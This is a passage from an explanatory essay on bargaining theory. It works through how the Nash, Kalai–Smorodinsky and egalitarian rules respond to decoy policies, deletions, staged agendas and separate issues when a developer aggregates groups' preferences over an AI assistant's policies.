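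A stronger decoy can make Group 1's favorite win on almost any list. Let F be the policy Group 1 likes best on the original list, with gains f₁ and f₂ for the two groups. Let g₁ be Group 1's gain from its second choice and m₂ be Group 2's ideal. The developer adds a policy (M,ε), where M is larger than f₁ and ε is close to zero. The scores are then:

- F: the smaller of f₁/M and f₂/m₂
- any other original policy: at most g₁/M
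- the decoy: ε/m₂

F's share for Group 1, f₁/M, is always larger than g₁/M. Its share for Group 2, f₂/m₂, is larger than g₁/M when

M > g₁ × m₂ / f₂.

F then beats every other original policy, and it also beats the decoy if ε is small enough. The argument works only if F is Group 1's unique first choice and gives Group 2 some gain. If Group 2 gains nothing, F scores zero whatever decoy is added.

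For A and B, the formula gives 5 × 6 / 4 = 7.5, as before. The less F gives Group 2, the larger M has to be. Suppose A gave Group 2 only 0.5 instead of 4. Without a decoy, B would win with a score of 0.714 to A's 0.083. The threshold would now be 60, so the developer could add the decoy (61, 0.01). A would then win with a score of about 0.083 to B's 0.082, and Group 2's gain would fall from 6 to 0.5.

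The developer can write any policy it likes, but it can't decide how much Group 1 values it, so a policy worth 61 to a group that values B at 5 may not exist. Group 1 may also exaggerate how much it values a policy. Suppose it values an extreme policy at 7.2. The rule picks B if the group reports that value truthfully, but picks A if it reports 12. The group has to exaggerate how much better the extreme policy is than the others, because multiplying all its utilities by the same factor would not change its shares. Kıbrıs describes a related result, that when two people divide goods under either the Nash or the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, each can gain by pretending to be less averse to risk.

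Someone who favors Group 2 can respond by adding another decoy. If the policy (1,12) joins A, B and C, both ideals are 12. A's score falls to 0.333 and B's remains 0.417, so B wins again. Only the ratio between the two ideals affects the choice. Juan Dubra made this an axiom in 2001, requiring that the choice stay the same if the chosen option remains available and all ideals change in the same proportion. Driesen explains that if both parties have to lower their hopes by the same proportion, neither has gained a stronger claim against the other. Here, two decoys that doubled both original ideals would halve the scores of A and B, and B would still win. But if only one side can add policies, it can change the ratio in its favor.

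### What happens when the groups draw lots

With only A and B on the list, the Kalai–Smorodinsky lottery gives Group 1 about 5.92 and Group 2 about 5.08. After the developer adds C, the best lotteries mix B and C. If q is the probability of C, equal shares require

(5 + 7q)/12 = (6 − 5q)/6,

so q = 7/17, or about 41 percent. Group 1 expects 7.88 and Group 2 expects 3.94, each about 66 percent of its ideal. Group 2 loses about 1.14, compared with 0.71 under the Nash rule. It also has a much larger chance of ending up with C, 41 percent instead of 24.

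As under the Nash rule, C is part of the winning lottery. But under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, a policy with no chance of selection can also change the result. Suppose the developer adds (10.5,0) to A and B instead of C. Group 1's ideal rises to 10.5, and A now gives each group exactly two thirds of its ideal. No lottery gives both groups more than that, so the rule picks A with certainty. Adding a policy that is never selected therefore lowers Group 2's expected gain from 5.08 to 4. The same addition doesn't change the Nash lottery, because the new policy's utilities add up to less than 11.

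Lotteries limit how much a decoy can hurt Group 2. A fair coin toss between the two groups' favorite policies gives each group at least half of its ideal. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule makes the smaller of the two groups' shares of their ideals as large as possible, so its choice must also give each group at least half. As long as B is on the list, Group 2 therefore expects at least 3, however large M becomes. The Nash rule with lotteries guarantees the same minimum. Without lotteries, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule doesn't, which is why Group 2 could end up with 0.5 in the example above.

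### Additions that make no difference

A decoy can move the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome only by changing the ideal point. Kalai and Smorodinsky proposed their rule partly in response to criticism of Nash's independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), but Roth showed in 1977 that it satisfies a weaker form of that axiom, which Driesen calls "IIA other than ideal point." If options disappear but the chosen one remains and the ideal point does not change, the choice does not change either.

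Nagahisa and Tanaka adapt Roth's condition to rules that allow ties and prove that, on finite lists, it is enough to check the condition for options added one at a time. If a new option leaves the ideal point unchanged and does not win, the winners must stay the same. If it wins alongside others, those others must be the options that won before it was added.

An added policy can therefore change the outcome only if it would win or if it raises some group's ideal. Suppose A, B and C are on the list and someone adds (11,2). It gives neither group a new highest utility, and its score of 0.333 is below A's 0.583, so A still wins. Adding a hundred similar policies would not change the result either.

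Deletions need the same check. If A has won against B and C, a developer can make B the winner again by deleting C, even though C lost. Deleting a losing policy can matter as much as deleting the winner, so anyone reviewing the list would have to know about every policy the developer dropped, including those that could not have been chosen.

Xu and Yoshihara report that Roth's condition singles out the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule when combined with scale invariance, a weak form of efficiency and a strict form of symmetry that requires equal gains in symmetric cases. Their result allows nonconvex feasible sets but requires them to contain every outcome that leaves no party better off than an available one does, so it doesn't cover short lists of policies. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) relaxes Nash's axiom in another way and derives solutions that bridge the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky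 solutions.

### Decoys that one group would reject

The ideal point counts only policies that both groups would accept, so a policy that would be disastrous for one group can't act as a decoy. If the developer adds a policy worth (40,−5) to a list containing A and B, and the groups can't draw lots, Group 2 would refuse the new policy, so Group 1's ideal stays at 7 and B still wins.

Kıbrıs mentions a 1978 variant by Ehud Kalai and Robert Rosenthal that calculates each group's ideal from all feasible options, including unacceptable ones. Group 1's ideal would then be 40, and A would score 0.175 and B 0.125, so Group 1 would get its preferred outcome because of a policy that Group 2 could never accept. A developer worried about decoys has good reason to prefer the original definition.

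Even the original definition excludes only policies that are worse than disagreement for some group. The policy (40,0) is allowed because it leaves Group 2 as well off as no agreement would, and it makes A win. How much the restriction helps therefore depends on the disagreement point. If Group 2 had a utility of 2 without an agreement, C would be excluded and could not raise Group 1's ideal. Measured from (0,2), A gives gains of 7 and 2 and B gives gains of 5 and 4, so B wins by 0.714 to 0.5 whether or not C is on the list.

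Lotteries can let unacceptable policies back in. Group 2 would reject (40,−5) on its own, which it considers worse than no agreement, but it might accept a lottery that usually produces B and otherwise produces (40,−5). Group 2 does no worse than disagreement as long as the probability of (40,−5) is at most 6/11. At that limit Group 1 expects about 24.1, which becomes its ideal payoff. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule then picks a lottery with a 24 percent chance of (40,−5), worth about 13.4 to Group 1 and 3.35 to Group 2. The developer can avoid this by removing unacceptable policies before forming any lotteries.

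### What changes with more than two groups?

Each additional group can disqualify decoys that it finds worse than disagreement. But it also adds another ideal payoff that a list-maker can raise, which creates a new kind of interference.

If we add a third group that values both A and B at 3, the policies become A = (7,4,3) and B = (5,6,3). With only these two on the list and no lotteries, Group 3 gets its full ideal either way, and B still wins because its smallest share is 0.714 and A's is 0.667. Adding (1,1,10), a policy that only Group 3 likes, raises Group 3's ideal to 10 and lowers its share under both A and B to 30 percent. That is now the smallest share under each policy, so A and B tie at 0.3. The added policy loses, with a smallest share of about 0.14, but it turns B's win into a tie even though Groups 1 and 2 disagree about A and B as much as before.

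The rule also stops distinguishing good compromises from wasteful ones. The policy (5,4,3) would tie with B at 0.3, even though B is better for Group 2 and no worse for anyone else.

The textbook Kalai–Smorodinsky rule can be inefficient even when lotteries are allowed. For example, if two policies give three groups utilities of (1,1,0) and (0,1,1), a coin toss between them gives expected utilities of (0.5,1,0.5). The textbook rule requires equal shares, so it selects (0.5,0.5,0.5), which takes half a unit from Group 2 without helping anyone. If such an outcome is available, the version of the rule that maximizes the smallest share ranks it equal to the coin toss. Driesen notes that the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is inefficient in a large class of problems.

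Imai (1983), in *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution*, avoids this waste with a lexicographic rule, which breaks ties by the next smallest share. With lotteries, the procedure Driesen describes works as follows when the groups have equal weight:

1. Start at the disagreement point and raise every group's share at the same rate until some group can go no further.
2. Fix the utilities of the groups that can't improve.
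3. Keep raising the other groups' shares at the same rate, and repeat until nobody can improve.

In the coin-toss example, all three groups reach 0.5 together. Groups 1 and 3 stop there, and Group 2 continues to 1. In the example with A, B and (1,1,10), A and B have the same smallest share, 0.3, so Imai's rule compares their next smallest shares, 0.667 for A and 0.714 for B, and selects B.

Imai proves that, for any number of parties, only his rule satisfies efficiency, symmetry, scale invariance, Roth's weakened independence condition and a modified form of individual monotonicity. As Driesen states it, the modified axiom protects a party from losing when a policy is added only if the addition leaves unchanged what all the others can achieve together, not just their individual ideals.

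Nagahisa and Tanaka prove that no rule for finite lists can avoid dominated options and also satisfy their five conditions, one of which is that small changes in the options should not cause large changes in the choice. The three-group example shows how sensitive Imai's rule can be to small changes. If Group 3 valued A at 3.01 instead of 3, A's smallest share would be 0.301, and A would win regardless of the other two groups' shares. Group 2's utility would fall by 2 because of a difference in Group 3's utility that is probably too small for any survey to detect.

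Imai's rule doesn't stop decoys from changing the outcome either, because it still measures gains against the ideal point. With the original two groups and A, B and C on the list, A's smallest share is 0.583 and B's is 0.417. There is no tie to break, so adding C still makes A win.

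## How far does the egalitarian rule resist changes to the list, including splitting it into stages?

Under the egalitarian rule, adding C = (12,1) to the list does not help Group 1 at Group 2's expense. If the groups must choose a single policy, B still wins, because the group that gains least gets 5 under B, compared with 4 under A and 1 under C. If they can draw lots, adding C makes both groups slightly better off. Neither the Nash rule nor the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule protects the groups this well. But the protection depends on measuring gains on a scale that nobody can change by editing the list, and part of it requires that the groups can throw gains away. It also fails when a developer splits policies into separate issues.

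The theorems come from economics, and the main example of splitting comes from moral philosophy. None of this work studies AI policies.

### What an added policy can do

The smallest gain any group gets from a policy doesn't depend on the rest of the list, so the egalitarian rule satisfies IIA, and decoys cannot change the outcome when the groups choose a single policy. *Disagreement point axioms and the egalitarian bargaining solution* (2011) derives the rule using IIA as one of the main axioms, along with a requirement that a party's payoff rise when its disagreement payoff does.

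A new policy can still win, but only if it gives both groups more than 5. The policy (16,2), which beats B under the Nash rule, loses here because Group 2 gains only 2. A developer who favors Group 1 could add (20,5.1), which would win and lower Group 2's gain from 6 to 5.1. No addition could reduce Group 2's gain below 5 as long as B stays on the list.

With lotteries, the rule starts from the mixture of A and B that gives each group 5.5. After the developer adds C, the best lottery mixes B and C. If q is the probability of C, equal gains require

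5 + 7q = 6 − 5q,

so q = 1/12 and each group expects about 5.58. The same addition lowers Group 2's expected gain to 4.79 under the Nash rule and to 3.94 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule.

More extreme additions don't help Group 1 much either. If the developer adds (40,1) to A and B, the egalitarian lottery gives that policy a probability of only 2.5 percent, and both groups expect 5.875. The more Group 1 likes the added policy, the smaller the probability needed to bring its expected utility level with Group 2's. Under the Nash rule, Group 1 would expect about 23.5 and Group 2 about 3.36.

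Kıbrıs calls the general property strong monotonicity:

If T contains S, and both have the same disagreement point, then every party gets at least as much from T as from S.

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules both violate it. Together with symmetry, a weak form of efficiency and the condition that moving every utility and the disagreement point by the same amounts moves the outcome equally, it leaves only the egalitarian rule. For the lotteries over A, B and C, the proof in Kıbrıs works as follows, if a group can always receive less than a policy would give it:

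1. Keep only the outcomes that give each group between 0 and 5.58. This set is a square, so symmetry and weak efficiency require the choice of (5.58,5.58).
2. Put the other outcomes back. By strong monotonicity, neither group may now receive less than 5.58.
3. No available outcome gives one group more than 5.58 without giving the other less, so the choice stays the same.

Unlike the proof for the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, this proof doesn't rescale the groups' utilities. *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games* (Samet and Kalai, 1985) extends the idea to situations where smaller coalitions can also make deals. Given some other weak axioms, egalitarian solutions are again the only monotonic ones.

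Strong monotonicity doesn't make a rule fair. Kıbrıs describes a dictatorial rule that gives one party as much as possible while everyone else gets their disagreement payoff. The rule satisfies IIA and strong monotonicity and doesn't need a common scale, but it violates symmetry.

Deleting a policy can still do harm. If the developer removes B after adding C, no lottery over the remaining policies gives Group 2 more than 4, so the highest gain that both groups can get falls from 5.58 to 4.

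### When gains cannot be thrown away

Strong monotonicity depends on free disposal, meaning that any group can receive less than a policy would give it without affecting the others. A short list of policies usually doesn't allow this, and strong monotonicity then fails.

Suppose the list contains only (4,9), so the egalitarian rule chooses it. If the developer adds (5,5), the rule switches to (5,5) because the smaller gain in that pair is 5, compared with 4 in (4,9). Group 1 gains one unit and Group 2 loses four.

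With free disposal, the rule could have chosen (4,4) at the start by discarding five units of Group 2's gain. Moving to (5,5) would then make both groups better off. But discarding gains in an AI system would mean deliberately serving Group 2 worse without serving Group 1 any better. A developer would struggle to justify that, and Group 2 could reasonably say that it had lost four units, going from nine to five.

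Even with lotteries, adding a policy to the list can still make a group worse off. With only A and C on the list, maximizing the smallest gain selects A, which gives Group 1 a gain of 7 and Group 2 a gain of 4. Adding B changes the gains to about 5.58 each, so Group 1 loses about 1.42. Under free disposal, the textbook rule would have given Group 1 a gain of only 4 before B was added.

A weaker guarantee holds even on a finite list. When someone adds a policy, the smallest gain cannot fall, because the previous choice is still available, so the group that gained least before cannot lose. A better-off group can lose, but it can't end up with less than the worst-off group had before. In the example above, Group 2 could not have fallen below 4.

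With a third group, this minimum may offer very little protection. In the earlier three-group example, A = (7,4,3) and B = (5,6,3) tie at 3. If the developer adds (3.1,3.1,3.1), the new policy wins. Group 3 gains 0.1, while Group 1 loses 3.9 if A would have won the tie, and Group 2 loses 2.9 if B would have. A version of the rule that broke ties by comparing the next smallest gains would also choose the new policy. A list-maker can therefore impose large losses on other groups by adding a policy that slightly raises the smallest gain.

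### Ratings that depend on the list

A common scale is hard to find. A developer might try to create one by asking each group to rate its least favorite listed policy 0 and its favorite 100, but this makes the scores depend on the list again.

With only A and B, each group gives its favorite 100 and the other policy 0. Both policies have a smallest rating of 0, so they tie. After the developer adds C, the ratings become:

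| Policy | Group 1's rating | Group 2's rating | Smallest rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28.6 | 60 | 28.6 |
| B | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| C | 100 | 0 | 0 |

A wins, so C has worked as a decoy. The ratings are the original utilities, rescaled. For example, A is 2 units better than B for Group 1, and the distance from B to C is now 7, so A gets 2/7 of 100 points.

Even adding a policy that both groups dislike can change which policy wins. If the developer adds (4.9,0) to A and B instead of C, A wins because its smallest rating is 66.7 and B's is 4.8. Adding (0,3.9) instead makes B win by 71.4 to 4.8. IIA doesn't prevent this, for the same reason as when the Nash rule takes its disagreement point from the list.

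Fixing only the zero point or only the unit isn't enough to stop C from changing the winner. If 0 always means disagreement but 100 still means each group's best listed policy, the ratings are the shares used by the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, and adding C makes A win, as it does under that rule. If everyone agrees on the size of a unit but the developer measures gains from each group's worst listed policy, adding C also makes A win, because A then gives the groups gains of 2 and 3, while B gives them 0 and 5.

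Greaves and Cotton-Barratt discuss a similar difficulty for methods that compare moral theories by giving their values the same spread. In their grant-making example, under the view that gives animals moral status, the gap between disease eradication and cash transfers is half of that view's range. Adding the rat experiments shrinks it to about 7 percent of the range. They mention versions that measure the spread over all possible options instead of the available ones, but add that the choice should not depend on which dominated options belong to that larger set, either.

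For AI policies, the two ends of the scale could be reference behaviors fixed before anyone writes the list, such as the model's current behavior and an agreed improvement. A group could then rate a new policy above 100 or below 0 without having to change its other ratings. This would protect the egalitarian rule from edits to the list. It wouldn't show that 50 points mean the same to both groups, and whoever picked the reference behaviors would still influence the outcome.

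Under the egalitarian rule, a group with larger utilities can end up worse off because it seems easier to satisfy, so it has an incentive to understate how much it gains. In one version of Kıbrıs's tariff example, the European Union's utility from a tariff t is 1 − t and the candidate country's is t, and all three rules set the tariff at one half. If the Union's utilities double, the egalitarian tariff rises to two thirds, which is worse for the Union, while the other two rules keep it at one half.

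### Building up the list in stages

A developer could present some policies first, let the groups reach a provisional agreement, and then add the rest. Kalai (1977), in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, introduced an axiom under which this makes no difference. Let c(S, d) be the outcome chosen from S when the disagreement point is d. As Rachmilevitch (2012), in *Gradual Negotiations and Proportional Solutions*, states the axiom, if T contains S, then

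c(T, d) = c(T, c(S, d)).

If the groups bargain over a smaller set first, treat the result as their new disagreement point, and then bargain over the full set, they must reach the same outcome as if they had started with the full set. This requirement is strong because, as O'Neill, Samet and colleagues (2004) point out in *Bargaining with an agenda*, it has to hold for every possible choice of the smaller set.

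Proportional solutions satisfy the axiom. They give the parties the largest feasible gains in a fixed ratio, such as 2 to 1. The egalitarian solution uses the ratio 1 to 1. On a graph, the outcome moves from the disagreement point along a straight line until it reaches the edge of the feasible set. The first stage stops partway along this line, and the second continues from there in the same direction, so bargaining in two stages ends at the same point as bargaining in one.

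The other two rules can change direction at the second stage. With lotteries over A, B and C, and with free disposal, the order of the stages has these effects:

| How the policies arrive | Egalitarian | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three together | (5.58,5.58) | (6.70,4.79) | (7.88,3.94) |
| A and B first, then C | (5.58,5.58) | (5.60,5.57) | (6.11,5.21) |
| A and C first, then B | (5.58,5.58) | (7.40,4.29) | (9.04,3.11) |

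A developer who favors Group 1 would hold B back until the second stage, and one who favors Group 2 would hold C back. Under the Nash rule, Group 2 gets 1.28 more when C is held back than when B is. The full list is the same either way, so a reviewer who saw only that list would not notice anything wrong.

The egalitarian column depends on free disposal, the assumption that any outcome worse than an available one is also available. If A and C come first and the groups can't throw gains away, the rule chooses A, and (7,4) becomes the new disagreement point. When B is added, both groups gain a third of a unit and finish at (7.33,4.33), so Group 1 keeps the advantage it got from the first stage. Rachmilevitch shows that the results for proportional solutions do not require lotteries, and notes that people may consider some issues too important to gamble on. But the proofs still assume free disposal.

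Rachmilevitch also studies what groups can do while they wait to learn which options will become available. They may want an interim agreement to protect them if talks break down, but they might refuse to sign one that would affect the final bargain. The paper's interim improvement axiom requires that there be an agreement that is better than disagreement for everyone and doesn't change the final outcome, whether or not the extra options arrive. Proportional solutions are the only ones that satisfy this axiom along with three mild conditions. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution satisfies the three conditions but not interim improvement.

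In the running example, the groups could sign an interim agreement worth (5,5) while the developer decides whether to add C. Under the egalitarian rule, each group would still get 5.5 without C and 5.58 with it. Under the Nash rule, the agreement would change nothing without C, but with C it would change the outcome from (6.70,4.79) to (5.70,5.50). Group 1 would therefore have a good reason not to sign if it expected the developer to add C.

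When the stages are very small, their order can matter more than the choice between the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules. O'Neill and colleagues study a feasible set that grows smoothly over time, with each agreement becoming the starting point for the next. As the stages shrink toward zero, both rules lead to the same path of agreements. At each moment, the parties split the new gains equally, comparing them at the rate at which one party's utility can currently be traded for the other's. This path requires no outside scale for comparing utilities, but it depends on the order in which options appear, which O'Neill and colleagues take as given.

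The egalitarian rule avoids that dependence by fixing the exchange rate in advance. Myerson (1977), in *Two-Person Bargaining Problems and Comparable Utility*, reaches a similar conclusion from a different condition on sequences of bargaining problems. Any two-party rule that meets this condition and three others must equalize the parties' gains on some scale.

### Whole policies or separate issues

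Kalai's axiom covers only provisional agreements, where the second stage reopens everything, so it does not apply to groups that settle one issue for good before moving on to the next.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate the danger with a person, Jenny, who faces two unrelated choices. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can donate a fixed sum to reducing extinction risk or to supporting homeless people. She gives equal credence to a utilitarian theory and a common-sense moral theory, which value the four combinations as follows:

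| Combination | Utilitarian theory | Common-sense theory |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, support homeless people | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, support homeless people | −10 | 10 |

The theories disagree on both choices, but for each theory one choice matters far more than the other. Under the utilitarian theory, making the better donation is worth 19 units and killing one person instead of letting two die is worth 1. Under the common-sense theory, 19 units are at stake in the killing and 1 in the donation.

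If Jenny applies the Nash rule to each choice separately, measuring gains from each theory's worst result, the earlier finding for two options implies that she tosses a fair coin both times, and the expected result is (0,0). If she treats the four combinations as one list with a disagreement point of (−10,−10), she lets two die and reduces extinction risk. She then follows each theory on the choice where its stakes are higher, and the result is (9,9).

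Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see this as a serious problem for the Nash rule. Nobody can consider all of life's decisions together, so a usable theory has to work on smaller problems. There is also no uniquely correct way to divide life into such problems. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call the requirement small-world consistency.

The egalitarian rule does even worse with the same numbers. In the first choice, the utilitarian theory can gain at most 1 unit and the common-sense theory can gain 19. To equalize their expected gains at 0.95, Jenny has to kill one person with a probability of 95 percent. For the same reason, she supports homeless people with a probability of 95 percent. Equalizing gains on each choice separately gives almost all the influence to the theory with less at stake. The combined result is (−8.1, −8.1), although the rule would choose (9, 9) from the full list of combinations.

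The same thing could happen with an AI assistant. Suppose two groups disagree about how it should discuss religion and how it should discuss gun laws, with the same stakes as in Jenny's case. The groups can trade a concession on one issue for a concession on the other if the developer lists policies that cover both issues, but not if it holds a separate vote on each issue and applies a bargaining rule each time.

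Settling each issue by a separate lottery never makes either group better off than bargaining over all the combinations, provided that the groups take opposite sides on every two-way issue, their values add up across issues, and gains are measured from each group's worst result. Under the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules, separate coin tosses give each group half of its largest possible gain, while bargaining over everything gives each at least half. Under the egalitarian rule, the separate lotteries are one of the mixtures available when the groups bargain over everything, so doing that can't lower the smallest gain.

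A developer who wants to favor one group can instead settle one issue in advance. For example, it could decide the issue Group 1 cares about most in Group 1's favor, then let the groups bargain over the other. The remaining options are (10,−10) and (9,9). If the developer measures gains from each group's worst remaining result, the Nash rule selects a fair coin toss between them, worth (9.5,−0.5), and the egalitarian rule selects a lottery worth (9.95,−9.05). If the developer keeps the disagreement point at (−10,−10), which reflects both issues, both rules choose (9,9) because Group 2's loss on the first issue counts in its favor on the second.

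Listing whole policies gives the developer a different way to steer the outcome, which is to leave some policies out. Ten yes-or-no issues can be combined in 1,024 ways, and nobody is likely to list them all. In the example with two issues, the developer could list only (10,−10) and (−10,10), each of which gives one group everything it wants. All three rules would then select a fair coin toss between them, with an expected result of (0,0), because the list omits the compromise worth 9 to each group. Separate votes prevent such omissions, but they also prevent the trade that makes the compromise possible.

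The groups could avoid some of this conflict by voting provisionally on each issue separately, then using the combined result as the disagreement point for bargaining over all the combinations. In the example, all three rules would reach (9,9) in the second stage. The developer would still have to make the good combinations available, and the groups would have to be willing to reopen what they had settled.

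Some rules work better when separate issues are decided permanently. A rule that adds up the groups' gains chooses (9,9) whether it considers the issues together or separately, because 19 is larger than 1 on both. *Multiple-issue bargaining and axiomatic solutions* (Ponsati and Watson, 1997) compares four procedures for bargaining over several issues and shows that the equally weighted sum is the only efficient and symmetric solution that gives the same result under all four. But adding up gains does little to protect a group that would lose heavily. In the running example, it would choose C, with a total of 13 against 11 for A and B, and leave Group 2 with a gain of 1.

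The Nash rule can also be consistent when the groups settle issues in sequence but put nothing into effect until they have settled them all. Ponsati and Watson call a rule agenda independent if this procedure gives the same result as negotiating everything at once. They prove that the Nash rule is the only one that combines agenda independence with efficiency, symmetry, scale invariance and a weak monotonicity condition. The Nash rule fails in Jenny's case because she makes each choice without considering the other.

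Groups with some power over the process may resist splitting the list into stages. *On efficient procedures for multi-issue negotiation* models two self-interested negotiators who face deadlines and don't know each other's. It finds that both do best when they negotiate all the issues as a package, rather than separately at the same time or one after another. Acharya and Ortner (2012), in *Delays and Partial Agreements in Multi-Issue Bargaining*, study two parties who can resolve one issue now and another only later. If each party cares more about a different issue, they may put off the first agreement until they can resolve both issues. When the model allows partial agreements, they may instead settle part of the first issue and leave the rest open to trade later. Groups consulted about an AI system could do the same only if the developer couldn't go ahead without their agreement.

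## Should the outcome depend on options that are not chosen?

If the groups must choose a single policy, adding C = (12,1) makes A win under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, but B still wins under the Nash and egalitarian rules. Anyone worried that list-makers could steer the outcome will prefer the two rules under which C changes nothing. Yet many economists think a fair compromise should depend on some options that nobody chooses. If they are right, those two rules may give Group 1 too little. The debate comes from economics and moral philosophy, and applying it to AI policies takes care.

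### One standard for every list

The main argument for IIA is consistency. If an arbitrator has judged B a better compromise than A and someone then withdraws C, the arbitrator learns nothing new about A or B and has no reason to reverse the judgment. *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* shows that an efficient and continuous rule that allows ties satisfies IIA exactly when one fixed ranking of outcomes explains all its choices. A similar result holds for the single-choice rules that Peters and Wakker studied.

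Consistency also has a practical benefit. Suppose a developer uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule to choose A from A, B and C, and its engineers then find they can't build C. The developer would have to switch to B, although nobody had planned to deploy C. Under a rule that satisfies IIA, the developer would keep A.

*Independence and Implementation* (2011) quotes the economist William Thomson on another defense, which he credits to Nash. It holds that negotiators seldom know exactly which options are available, and that a compromise under discussion competes only with options fairly similar to it. This defense fits a published list of policies less well, because everyone can see what is on the list. Lotteries also weaken it, because they can create similar options out of very different ones. C is very different from B, but a lottery with a 1 percent chance of C and a 99 percent chance of B is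 similar to B.

Satisfying IIA does not make a standard fair, since even a dictatorial rule satisfies it. *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining* (Navarro and Veszteg, 2020) reports laboratory support for IIA, but this does little to show that a standard is fair, because an arbitrator may have good reason to depart from what bargainers usually do.

### What a group could have had

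Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa discussed the best-known objection in 1957. Suppose two people can divide money anywhere along a straight line from ($10, $0) to ($0, $100). The Nash rule gives the first person $5 and the second $50. Now suppose the second person can get at most $50. The Nash division is still available, so IIA requires the same choice, which now gives the second person the most they could possibly get.

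Critics find this unreasonable. They argue that a person's best attainable result shapes what that person can fairly aspire to, so the second person should get less with the cap than without it. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule has this effect. Without the cap, it also chooses ($5, $50), but with the cap it gives the first person about $6.67 and the second about $33.

Luce and Raiffa wrote that they no longer found the objection persuasive. Either person can refuse to agree and leave both with nothing, so the hope of getting $100 was never realistic. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, however, don't treat IIA as beyond dispute, and they think the point about aspirations has roughly as much merit for moral theories as for people.

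Thomson's version of the objection concerns one-sided deletions, which remove only options that are better for one party than the current outcome and worse for the other. Thomson asks why the compromise should not then move against the party that lost them. In the running example, deleting A and C would remove every policy that Group 1 prefers to B, but the Nash rule would still choose B.

A related criticism of IIA concerns bargaining power. Nakamura (2025), in *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives and generalized Nash bargaining solutions*, notes that IIA requires the same choice even when shrinking the feasible set greatly changes the balance of power. But Nakamura adds that this matters only if the outcome ought to reflect power. If an independent standard of social welfare exists, the criticism fails and scale invariance becomes the doubtful axiom.

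For AI policies, the argument from power seems weaker than the argument from aspirations. When a developer applies a formula to survey answers, the groups aren't negotiating, and they have little power to lose unless they can block deployment. The argument from aspirations is about fairness, so it doesn't depend on whether anyone negotiates.

### Aspirations that a list-maker can create

In the money example, the second person could have received $100 before the cap, whereas C is available only because the developer wrote it down. If the developer would never deploy C, Group 1 has no serious claim to a utility of 12, yet the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule treats C the same as a policy the developer would deploy. No rule that uses only the groups' utilities can separate these cases, because the utilities are the same in both.

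Requiring the developer to deploy whatever wins doesn't solve this. C loses by a wide margin under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, so the developer can safely promise to deploy it if it wins.

One-sided deletions raise the same difficulty, because a developer can also change the Kalai–Smorodinsky winner by deleting C. A rule that compensates groups for losing real opportunities therefore also lets a list-maker gain by inventing opportunities or hiding real ones.

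Someone who accepts the argument from aspirations needs a way to check which policies are sincere, or a measure of each group's best result that doesn't come from the list. A rule that satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) blocks decoys without either, though it doesn't stop someone from leaving a policy off the list or adding one that wins. It also doesn't respond to real changes in what the groups could have had.

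### Responding to lost options, but only so far

Several economists have looked for a middle position. Rachmilevitch's *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions* defines, for two parties and convex feasible sets, what it means for a rule to be at least as independent as the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule.

Suppose the new rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule choose the same outcome from some set, and other options are then removed while that outcome and the disagreement point remain. IIA would keep the choice the same, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule might move it. The axiom allows the new rule to move its choice only in the same direction as the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, and no further.

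Rachmilevitch adds two mild conditions. The rule must ignore options that are worse than disagreement for either party, and in triangular feasible sets it must give each party at least the average of its best result and its disagreement payoff. Each party then always gets at least the smaller of its Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky payoffs. The proof is short:

1. Find the Nash outcome of the feasible set, and draw a triangle around the set so that this outcome is the midpoint of the triangle's outer edge.
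2. In the triangle, the Nash rule, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and the new rule all choose that midpoint.
3. Cut the triangle back to the original set. The midpoint is still available, so the new rule must choose an outcome between it and the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome.

In the running example with lotteries and free disposal, Group 2 gets between 5.08 and 5.5 under these bounds when only A and B are on the list, and between 3.94 and 4.79 after the developer adds C. Adding C therefore reduces what Group 2 gets by at least 0.29 and at most 1.56 under any rule that meets the three conditions. The developer can count on C to help Group 1 whichever of these rules the groups adopt. Each group is still guaranteed at least half its ideal, as it is under both rules with lotteries.

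The egalitarian rule satisfies IIA but falls outside these bounds, because it gives Group 1 less than both the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules do when A, B and C are on the list.

The payoff bounds don't settle whether IIA is right. Rachmilevitch shows that adding IIA to them leaves only the Nash rule, while adding individual monotonicity instead leaves only the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. The definition is also awkward, as Rachmilevitch acknowledges, because a rule that hardly responds to the deletion can still fail the test by moving slightly in the opposite direction to the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule.

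Nakamura weakens IIA differently, applying it only when all parties have the same maximum utility as one another, both before and after options are removed. Together with scale invariance, this axiom works like Dubra's. It prevents decoys from changing the outcome if they leave the parties' ideals unchanged or raise them all in proportion, but it doesn't prevent C from doing so, because C raises only Group 1's ideal.

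The rules that satisfy this axiom and Nakamura's other conditions score each option by a weighted product of the parties' shares of their ideals. The weights can vary from option to option. Here is a simple case for two groups, where t is between 1/2 and 1:

score = (smaller share)^t × (larger share)^(1 − t)

Setting t = 1/2 ranks policies as the Nash rule does, and t = 1 gives the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. With C on the list, Group 1 has the smaller share under both A and B. Choosing A over B multiplies that share by 7/5 and multiplies Group 2's share by 4/6, so A wins if

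(7/5)^t × (4/6)^(1 − t) > 1,

which requires t to be above about 0.547. A rule only a little way from Nash's is thus already open to the decoy. Below that value, no decoy can make A beat B, however much Group 1 likes it. The threshold depends on how far ahead B is. If the Nash products of A and B were closer, t would have to be closer to 1/2 to keep B safe.

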